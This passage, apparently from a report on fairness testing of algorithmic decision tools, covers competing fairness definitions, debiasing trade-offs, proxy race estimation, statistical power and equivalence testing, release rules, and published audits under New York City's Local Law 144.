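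Forcing the rates to match can then create a double standard. In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that a court should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. Equalising false positive rates would require a cutoff of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text assigns these cutoffs to the opposite groups, but their explanation only makes sense this way round.) The court would detain white defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 30% risk. Because much violent crime happens within communities, the more lenient cutoff could harm Black communities.

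A group's false positive rate can also fall while its situation gets worse. Suppose 500 Black defendants would not reoffend, and a court detains 100 of them. Police then begin arresting people for minor drug offences, which brings in another 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend. The court releases all of the new defendants. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody in the original group is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

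Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone, based on the costs and benefits of the decision. For example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the cutoff is 50%. This standard is attractive if the estimates are accurate, but if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the estimates are wrong and the error affects the decision. They acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting outcomes that are less open to biased recording, such as arrests for violent crime.

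Hellman accepts part of the criticism, treating an imbalance between false positives and false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. The data may be biased, or the tool may be adding to an earlier injustice. This seems the most sensible way to use error rates. In the fraud example, an honest person in group A is two and a half times as likely to be investigated as an honest person in group B. That difference needs an explanation, even if it turns out to be an innocent one.

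### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity and calibration matter most when a person uses a tool's score to make a decision. A judge who sees a risk score of seven needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the judge has an incentive to treat defendants with the same score differently depending on their group.

Women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with that score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A court that used one cutoff for both would therefore have detained some women who posed less risk than men it released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this. Calibration may therefore require a model to use a protected trait such as sex.

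A calibrated score can still discriminate. Suppose half the people in a mostly Black neighbourhood have a 5% risk of defaulting on a loan and the other half have a 35% risk. A bank that ignores everything but the address gives them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated because it matches their average risk. If the bank lends only to people with scores below 10%, it turns everyone away, including the half with a 5% risk. A calibration test can't detect this, because it checks whether scores are right on average, not whether the bank used the information it had.

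Tests of calibration and predictive parity can also give different results. The probabilities in the fraud example are perfectly calibrated, but 50% of the people flagged in group A committed fraud, compared with 60% in group B. A tester should check calibration if people will use the score itself, and predictive parity if they will see only a flag or a recommendation.

### What a gap can hide

All these definitions compare one group with another, so a gap of zero doesn't show whether the model works well for either group. The screening tool originally had true positive rates of 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B. There are many ways to close that gap, including lowering group A's rate.

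| Change | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Group B gains | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Group B gains what group A loses | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Only group A loses | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both groups lose | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The employer draws lots | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the gap closes without helping anyone, which researchers call levelling down. In the last row, the employer still selects 850 of the 2,000 people, but at random. A lottery satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds whatever the base rates are, and it also satisfies predictive parity if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly note that giving everyone the same score meets all three of their conditions if base rates are equal.

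A tool can also score better on a fairness measure by becoming less accurate for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the risk scores of Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. False positive rates for Black and white defendants became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. A court using these scores would choose which Black defendants to detain almost at random.

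Earlier studies of image and language models found that debiasing often lowered performance for every group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) checked in *Software Fairness Dilemma* whether this also happens with tabular data, such as application forms and court records. They applied eight debiasing methods to 44 tasks, which combined four types of model with five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They ran each method 20 times on every task.

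Debiasing usually raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate and lowered the advantaged group's. The 32 tasks that involved a single protected trait gave 256 combinations of task and method. The disadvantaged group's rate rose significantly in 164 of them and fell in eight. The advantaged group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19. The table shows the average results for reweighting.

| | Advantaged group, before | Advantaged group, after | Disadvantaged group, before | Disadvantaged group, after |
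|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 48.9% | 44.6% | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% | 64.6% | 60.5% | 66.1% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 26.7% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. That description fits reweighting well but the other methods only roughly. One of them, FairSMOTE, which adds artificial records to balance the data, raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 8.1 percentage points and lowered the advantaged group's by 3.5. Equal changes in percentage points can also affect very different numbers of people when one group is much larger.

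In the 12 tasks that combined two traits, such as sex and race, the most advantaged group usually lost and the least advantaged usually gained. The groups in between had more mixed results.

The difference from the image and language studies may come from overfitting, though the study didn't test this directly. Large image models can meet a fairness constraint almost perfectly on their training data and then perform worse on new data. The tabular models still made errors on 9% of their training data, and the gains and losses looked similar on new data. Levelling down can also happen with tabular data. In a simulation in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a method meant to equalise the share of wrong selections increased that share in both groups.

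Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid the trade-off by applying MirrorFair, a recent method that had performed well, only to the disadvantaged group and leaving decisions for the advantaged group unchanged. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the disadvantaged group almost the same results, avoided the advantaged group's losses, and kept accuracy about the same in 28 of the 32 tasks. But the selection-rate gap was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. A developer who looked only at that gap would often have rejected this version, even though it was better for the advantaged group and about as good for the disadvantaged group.

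However, that version increased the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, and an employer with a fixed number of interviews can't increase that rate. It also treats people differently according to their group, which may be illegal in hiring. Still, the result shows why a test report should give each group's rates before and after debiasing, not only the gap between them.

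### From a decision to a primary definition

Official guidance rarely settles which fairness definition to test. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI governance frameworks offer little help in choosing between competing kinds of fairness. The arguments above suggest asking the following questions in order.

1. **Does the tool predict the right thing?** If not, change the target before measuring fairness. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a US health system tool that predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting need more directly would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.
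2. **Is a positive decision a benefit or a burden?** Write the answer in plain words, because the technical terms can mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for example, treat the bad outcome as positive and therefore use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates.
3. **Are the recorded outcomes reliable, including for people who were rejected or never checked?** If not, and if the missing or doubtful outcomes could change the result, choose demographic parity for now and start collecting better outcomes.
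4. **Will somebody else interpret the score?** If so, choose calibration, and also test the decisions that people make with the score.
5. **Which mistake does the most harm to the person?** Choose equal opportunity if it is a wrongful refusal, false positive parity if it is a wrongful flag, and equalized odds if both are serious.
6. **How large a gap is acceptable, and how badly may any group fare?** Set a limit for the gap and a minimum standard for each group, so that levelling down or a lottery can't pass.

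The first of questions 3 to 5 that has a clear answer determines the primary definition. The table applies these questions to a tool that chooses whom to interview and to a check for benefit fraud.

| | Hiring tool | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Performance in the job, not similarity to past hires | Actual fraud, not past suspicion |
| Positive decision | A benefit (an interview) | A burden (an investigation) |
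| Reliable outcomes | Usually not, since managers chose whom to hire and rated them | Often good enough if fraud is rare |
| Who uses the result | The tool selects people directly | A flag starts an investigation |
| Worst mistake for the person | Rejecting a qualified applicant | Investigating an honest person |
| Primary definition | Demographic parity, separately for each job | False positive parity |
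| Minimum standard | No group's true positive rate falls, as far as the employer can measure it | The check finds far more fraud than random selection would |

For the hiring tool, equal opportunity is the better long-term goal, because the main harm is a wrongful refusal. The employer can adopt it after independent reviewers have judged a sample of past applications, including rejected ones. Until then, a low impact ratio is a reason to investigate. If the reviewers find that 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, a tool that selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups would produce a ratio of 0.76. If they find no difference between the groups, a ratio that low probably means the tool or its data has a problem.

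When fraud is rare, the fraud check's false positive rate can be estimated closely even if outcomes are missing. Suppose 2% of a group commit fraud and the check flags 10% of the group. The false positive rate must then be between 8.2% and 10.2%, however many of the fraudsters the check catches. The range is much wider when fraud is common, and the agency would then have to investigate a random sample of the people it didn't flag to estimate the rate.

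False positive parity is the better primary definition here because it gives honest applicants in every group the same chance of being wrongly flagged. A fraud team could also follow Amsterdam and equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants. But if one group has a smaller share of honest applicants, each of them would then be more likely to face a needless investigation.

### Who should choose, and when

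A data scientist can work out which fairness definitions are compatible, but can't say how many needless investigations are worth accepting to detect one fraud. The organisation that makes the decisions should answer that question with the people those decisions affect. Staff who know how outcomes were recorded should judge whether the records are reliable. A vendor should not choose the definition alone, because it benefits if its product passes.

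Ragnedda and Ruiu go further, arguing that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it, not just report harm afterwards. Their opinion piece offers no evidence that this makes systems fairer. Involving communities may not produce agreement either, as the objections of Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients showed. A named person therefore has to make the final choice and explain it.

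That person should record the choice before anyone sees the tool's results. Otherwise, a team can calculate every measure and publish the one that looks best. The COMPAS dispute shows how easily this could happen, since the same scores passed the company's test and failed ProPublica's. In Amsterdam, too, the direction of the bias depended on the measure.

Testing several fairness definitions also makes it more likely that an unfair tool will pass at least one by chance. Suppose it has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests were independent, it would pass at least one 67% of the time. Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

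The record should name the primary definition, the groups, the tool's cutoff, the largest acceptable gap and the minimum standard for each group. Bell and colleagues likewise recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts. The team should still publish the other measures, so readers can see what the team gave up by choosing the primary definition.

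A team that chooses a definition early, while it knows little about its data, may pick a measure it can't calculate reliably. It can reduce this risk by first examining base rates, group sizes and missing outcomes, without looking at the tool's decisions. If it later finds a serious problem with the labels, it can change the definition, provided it explains why and publishes the results under both definitions.

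## Running the test before release

Once a team has chosen its primary definition, it can write the rest of the test plan on one page. The table shows a plan for the screening tool from the first section.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to invite an applicant to an interview |
| People affected | Everyone who applies for a warehouse job at the client's three sites |
| Unit of analysis | One application, with separate results for each job |
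| Cutoff | A score above 60 |
| Test data | Every application from the past six months |
| Group membership | Applicants' answers to a voluntary survey |
| Primary measure and limit | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Minimum standard | No group's true positive rate falls |
| Version | The exact model file, prompt, software and hardware |

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) set out a similar protocol for insurance prices. They warn that a team that picks its tests or limits after seeing the data can no longer rely on the tests' stated error rates.

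The result of a fairness test can depend on the unit of analysis. Pymetrics' models passed the four-fifths rule when all jobs were combined but failed it in 82 positions. Repeat applicants also matter, because ten applications from one person provide less information than ten from different people. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used hospital records covering 19,938 stays by 13,998 patients, so they calculated their margins of error by patient rather than by stay.

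### Drawing the test cases

The simplest test data that resemble deployment are all the applications from a recent period. The team should keep the incomplete forms and badly scanned CVs that researchers usually remove, because the tool will have to process them. The team should exclude any application it used to train the model or tune the debiasing method. It can calculate selection rates from thousands of unlabelled applications.

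Error rates do need labels, and a natural sample may contain very few qualified people from a small group. The team can deliberately draw more of them and then correct the proportions with weights:

weight = share of real applications ÷ share of the test set

Suppose a balanced test set has 250 people in each combination of group and outcome. In real use, 70% of applicants belong to group A and 30% to group B. Among group A applicants, 30% are qualified, compared with 10% of group B applicants.

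| | Share of test set | Share of real applications | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Group A, unqualified | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| Group B, qualified | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Group B, unqualified | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.08 |

In the earlier example, the tool had an impact ratio of 1.0 on the balanced test but 0.68 in real use. Applying these weights to the balanced test results gives the correct 0.68. The weighted selection rate for group B has a typical error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a natural sample of the same size. Weights correct only the proportions, so they don't help if the qualified people in the test set differ from the qualified people who will apply.

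Weighting can change whether a model passes a fairness test on real data. Zhang and Chu used Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight language model, to predict from US census records whether each of 20,000 Californians had a job. The equalized odds gap between men and women was 0.052 without weights and 0.035 with the weights that match the survey to the population. With a limit of 0.05, the same predictions pass only when weighted.

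### Finding out who belongs to each group

Self-report is the best source, and the employer can collect it in a voluntary survey, separate from the application, that neither the tool nor the hiring managers see. Many people will not answer (race was missing for about 60% of pymetrics' applicants). The team knows the tool's decision for everyone, so it can at least compare selection rates between people who answered and people who did not. A large difference suggests that the results may not hold for the whole group.

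Without self-reports, US lenders and regulators often estimate race from names and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied a common method, BIFSG, which multiplies three numbers for each race r:

P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(area | r)

The method then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a person's surname are Black and 60% are white. Their first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and the share of all Black people who live in their area is three times the share of all white people who do. The products are 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6) = 80%. The method assumes that names and areas are unrelated within each race, which is wrong wherever relatives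 live near each other.

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, giving each voter the most probable label. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. But the method labelled only 65% of self-described Black voters as Black, and labelled 32% of them white.

Such errors usually shrink a gap, because each labelled group contains members of the other. If the errors have nothing to do with the tool's decisions, then for two groups

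measured gap = true gap × (correct share of label A + correct share of label B − 1)

Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. If 90% of the people labelled A and 75% of those labelled B are labelled correctly, the measured rates are 48.8% and 41%. The measured ratio is 0.84, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule.

Errors related to the decisions can have the opposite effect. Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender, and compared Black and white voters.

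| How the researchers assigned race | Black–white gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-report | $2.66 |
| BIFSG, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| BIFSG, full result | $3.42 |

Mixing alone would have cut the estimated gap by about a third, but the full estimate was 29% too high. This is probably because both BIFSG and premiums depend on where people live. BIFSG often classifies Black people in mostly white areas, where premiums tend to be lower, as white. This dataset probably exaggerates the problem, since its premiums depended only on postcode, age and gender.

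Weighting by the probabilities, instead of giving each person a single label, doesn't solve this. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the weighted estimate is biased whenever decisions still depend on race after accounting for the other information, which is what a fairness test is meant to detect. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that estimated membership alone generally can't determine the size of a gap. A team that has to estimate race should therefore ask a random sample of a few hundred applicants for their own answers, check how the errors vary with the tool's decisions, and report the gap as a range.

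### Freezing the model and comparing versions

The team should test the exact version it plans to release, including the software and hardware that run it. Companies often run large models with less precise arithmetic to save money. Zhang and Chu kept Mistral's cutoff and the census records the same but stored most numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. The model then predicted a job for 54% of people instead of 45%, and the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, within the limit of 0.05. The 8-bit version met the limit mainly because it predicted jobs for more people. When the researchers made both versions predict jobs for the same number of people, the 8-bit version's gap was 0.054, above the limit.

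This example is extreme. Smaller changes in arithmetic altered very few decisions and, without survey weights, no verdicts. None of the settings changed a result under the four-fifths rule. Retraining had a bigger effect. A small neural network retrained from a new random start got a different verdict in 6 of 60 tests. A test of one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version. If another company hosts the model and can update it without notice, the team should run the whole test within a few days and record the version and date.

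The team should run the original and the debiased model on the same cases. Agrawal and colleagues found that debiased models were often less fair than the originals on new data, so a good result for the debiased model alone doesn't show that debiasing helped. Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the original model selects 600 of 1,000 qualified people in group B, and the debiased model selects 650, adding 80 people the original rejected and rejecting 30 it selected. The improvement is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.0 points. If the team had tested each model on a different 1,000 people, the margin would have been about 4.2 points.

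A report that gives only the gap would leave out the 30 people who lost their place. The team should publish each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for both models, along with the number of decisions that changed in each direction. If people currently make the decisions, the team should also publish their selection rates on the same cases.

The team can use a paired bootstrap to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in a gap between groups. In each round, the team draws a new sample from the test cases at random, allowing repeats, calculates both models' gaps on that sample and subtracts one from the other. After 1,000 or more rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

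### How many people the test needs

Suppose the tool selects 42 of 100 people from group B and 500 of 1,000 from group A. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which meets the four-fifths rule. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where s is a selection rate and n the number of people:

standard error = √[(1 − s_B)/(n_B s_B) + (1 − s_A)/(n_A s_A)] = √(0.58/42 + 0.50/500) = 0.122

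95% interval = 0.84 × e^(±1.96 × 0.122) = 0.66 to 1.07

The data are consistent with anything from a serious disadvantage for group B to a slight advantage. If the tool had selected three fewer people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.78. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B's 100 people, so adding people from group A would barely reduce it.

Error rates need more data still, because they use only some of the cases. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

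n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. For true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,090 qualified people per group. If only 10% of applicants are qualified, the team needs about 10,900 applicants per group. If group A has ten times as many qualified people as group B, group B needs only about 640.

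Few teams have that much data. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that test sets in research on higher education rarely exceed 2,000 cases, and suggests combining data from several institutions. A team that does this should calculate the gap within each institution or job and then average the gaps, since pooling the raw counts can hide a gap or create one. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average, so the team should also report the gap for each institution or job.

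The same gap is easier to detect when the rates are near 0 or 1. Telling 0.98 from 0.93 takes only about 270 qualified people per group. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses this to measure bias, treating a gap as larger if a smaller sample would reveal it. This can rank tools differently from gap size, so a team should not switch measures after seeing the results.

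Fairness tests of pricing tools need a different calculation of the margin of error. Auditors often use a regression to compare the prices of similar customers, and the standard formula treats those prices as partly random. But most pricing tools always give the same customer the same price, so the uncertainty comes from which customers are in the sample. When Huang and Hooker corrected the formula for quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, standard errors changed by a factor of up to 2.6, with some rising and others falling.

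### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small test will rarely find any. For example, the difference between 42% of 100 people and 50% of 1,000 is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), although the true impact ratio could be as low as 0.66. In a very large test, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant.

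Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. The test assumes that the gap exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise. The team calculates a 90% interval for the gap, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error at each end, and compares it with the limit. The table uses a limit of 5 percentage points in either direction.

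| Measured gap | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −1 to 3 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 1 point | −7 to 9 | No significant difference | Insufficient information |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | Significant difference | Pass |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | Significant difference | Fail |

The lower end of the impact ratio's interval has to be above 0.80 to pass. The example's 90% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.03, so the verdict is "insufficient information". If the measured rates stayed at 42% and 50%, the team would need about 2,700 people in each group to pass.

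The closer the true gap is to the limit, the more data the team needs. With a limit of 5 points and true positive rates of exactly 0.80 in both groups, about 1,100 qualified people per group give the tool an 80% chance of passing. With a true gap of 2 points, the same chance requires about 2,280 per group.

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) applied this method to their own company's product after its release. The product helps US health insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment. It either recommends approval or sends the case to a person. The team froze the model, compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, and set a limit of 5 percentage points for differences in the error rate.

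The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points, well within the limit. Race was recorded for only 920 patients. The interval for race was just within the limit (−4.8 to 3.7), but it exceeded the limit after the researchers adjusted for sex and the medical guideline involved (−4.7 to 5.5). Selvaraj and colleagues called the result on race inconclusive. Both intervals for race included zero, so a less careful vendor could have reported no significant difference.

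Their limit was generous, however. With an average error rate of about 6%, it would accept a group with a rate of almost 11%. The error rate also combines wrongful approvals with needless referrals to a person, which can delay care. If one group had more wrongful approvals and another had more needless referrals, their overall error rates could still match. A separate limit for each kind of error, set in proportion to how common it is, would be stricter.

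### Testing many groups

A team that tests 20 groups at the 5% level can expect one false alarm even if the tool treats them all equally. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics' positions, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k/m. It then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

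| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged without correction | Flagged with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The correction makes it harder to flag a group, which favours the developer. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where the main risk is a false accusation, and screening for one, where the main risk is missing it. A regulator bringing a case needs the correction, but a team deciding whether to release its own tool is screening, so it should also investigate the fourth group.

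Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if release requires every group to pass. A tool that treats one group badly has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But this requirement also makes a fair tool more likely to fail. With ten groups and an 80% chance of passing each test, a fair tool would pass all ten only 11% of the time if the results were independent. The team should plan for a larger sample or test fewer groups.

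Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect unfairness, which *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls the "no-power" zone. If a tool selects 10% of applicants overall, it has about a 5% chance of rejecting everyone in a subgroup of 28, even if it treats them the same as other applicants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* offers intervals that account for the size of small subgroups, but these can only show how uncertain the team's estimates are. A name-swapping test can add some evidence, because the team can create as many matched applications as it likes.

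### Stress tests

Conditions will change after release, so the team should repeat the calculation under the changes it can foresee.

The team can test a change in base rates without new data. If the tool's error rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and half of group A is qualified, the impact ratio drops below 0.80 once fewer than a third of group B's applicants are qualified. A client may know whether that is likely. The team should also vary the mix of people within each group, for example by doubling the weight of applicants with career breaks, because this can change the error rates.

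Clients with many applicants may interview only the top 10%, and impact ratios are usually lower at that cutoff. The team should calculate the ratio at every cutoff it allows clients to use.

If the data come from several sites, the team can train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each site. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* cites a widely used sepsis prediction tool that missed most septic patients when outside researchers tested it, despite the vendor's claims.

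The team should prompt a language model with the client's real job description and company details, and vary the wording, how selective the model is told to be, and whether it explains its answer. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points when they used realistic prompts on models that had looked fair with simple ones.

A team that tests a model under enough conditions will find one where it fails, so the team should decide in advance which conditions belong to the intended use. A failure under those conditions blocks release. Any other failure leads to a restriction in the contract, such as a ban on interviewing fewer than the top 30% of candidates.

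### A silent run

In a silent run, the tool processes live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. *The silent trial* describes a silent run of a model that detects a blocked kidney in infants. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live cases, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

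That trial measured accuracy, but a silent run can also check fairness. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* includes subgroup checks in this stage. In Amsterdam, a silent run would have shown, before anyone faced an investigation, how many people from each group the welfare model flagged.

In a silent run, staff decisions are an independent comparison only if staff don't see the tool's output. Because they don't see it, the run can't show how people will respond to the tool's recommendations. It also can't show how rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

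The required sample size determines how long the test must run. A client that receives 200 applications a week from group B would collect 2,700 in about 14 weeks, enough for a fairly precise impact ratio. Collecting the 10,900 needed to compare true positive rates would take just over a year. Most teams will have to run a shorter test, which can still reveal broken inputs, unexpected selection rates and large gaps.

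### Rules for release, delay and rollback

The team should agree on what each result will lead to before it sees any of them.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Every group passes the equivalence test, the minimum standards hold and the silent run shows no new problem | Release |
| At least one result is "insufficient information" and none is a fail | Delay and collect more cases, or run a limited trial in which people decide without relying on the tool |
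| Any group fails, or a minimum standard is not met | Find the cause, fix it and test again on new cases |
| After release, a selection rate or gap crosses a warning level | Investigate by a set deadline |
| After release, a gap clearly exceeds the limit | Return to the previous process and review the affected decisions |

Retesting a tool after a fix requires new cases, because a team that keeps adjusting the tool until it passes on the same cases may be fitting the test set. Repeated testing also makes a chance pass more likely. A tool whose true gap is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one equivalence test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

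Returning to the previous process is not always fairer. If the original model is already in use and has a larger gap than the debiased model, keeping it while the team improves the debiased one does more harm. The rules should allow the debiased model to replace it if the paired comparison shows a clear improvement and no group is worse off, even if the debiased model has not yet passed the test.

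After release, the team should track each group's number of applicants, selection rate and missing information, separately for each job. It should also keep checking outcomes for a random sample, including some people the tool rejected. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing is wrong, so a single bad month should trigger an investigation, not an automatic rollback. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* also recommends setting in advance the performance criteria for each subgroup and the corrective action for missing them.

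Changes in the data can give an earlier warning. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) compared gaps in the training data with gaps in the resulting models over 1,600 rounds of training and testing. When the random training subsets varied more from round to round, the two gaps mostly rose and fell together. Checking the data is therefore a useful way to spot possible problems, and it takes much less computation than retraining. But the study used only simulated changes, and equal outcomes in the data don't guarantee a fair model. A change in the model, prompt, cutoff, hardware or type of client should trigger a new test regardless of the result of the data check.

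### What the test misses and what it costs

Even a careful test can't correct biased outcomes that the team mistakes for the truth. It doesn't cover people who never applied because they didn't see the advertisement, or traits the team has no data on, such as disability. It also covers only one tool and one decision at a time, so every position could pass its own fairness test even if some applicants are rejected by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics got no recommendation at all. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

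For most small developers, labelling the test data costs more than running the model. Zhang and Chu paid the equivalent of about $42 per million decisions to run a small open-weight language model with full 32-bit arithmetic, so running it on 10,000 applications would cost less than 50 cents. Running their larger model on the same number would cost about $4. Models that write out their reasoning cost more. To compare true positive rates when 10% of applicants are qualified, reviewers would have to read and label about 21,800 applications, which would take more than 3,600 hours at ten minutes each.

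A small developer can avoid most of that cost by first comparing selection rates across groups, which requires no labels, and adding a name-swapping test and a short silent run. Reviewers can then label a few hundred cases, which is enough to detect a gap of 15 or 20 percentage points in true positive rates if the sample includes enough qualified people. A vendor with several small clients can combine their data, as long as it compares groups within each job.

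Equivalence testing still puts small developers at a disadvantage, because a fair tool with too little data fails the test just as an unfair one does. Significance testing would be easier for them to pass, but it would reward any developer for collecting less data. A limited trial is a reasonable compromise. The developer states which groups it could not test and how large a gap it could have missed, and people keep making the decisions until there are enough cases to test the tool.

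## What laws and developers require before release

New York City requires employers to publish the results of a specific fairness calculation for some hiring tools, but it sets no pass mark. The European Union will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, without prescribing a calculation. US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing rules against unequal effects.

### New York City's bias audits

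Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The law uses one measure, the impact ratio, which auditors calculate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age or disability.

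Using the median can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. In the earlier example of two groups with slightly different average scores, an employer that interviews only the top 10% would publish a ratio of 0.85 when its actual ratio is 0.70.

The rules on data are even looser, because an auditor can combine records from several employers that use the same tool, including records for different jobs. An employer whose own impact ratio is well below 0.8 can then publish a pooled ratio that looks fine. Pooling hid disparities like this in the pymetrics records.

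If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use "test data", which the law defines only as data that do not come from using the tool on real candidates or employees.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The published audits may show less bias than is typical, because an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

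Three-quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make the source clear. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives every group about the same average whatever the tool does. Another report used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

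Even when the records were real, a reader often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to include results from the same analyses, which the law allows. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for, so readers couldn't check for adverse impact in a particular position.

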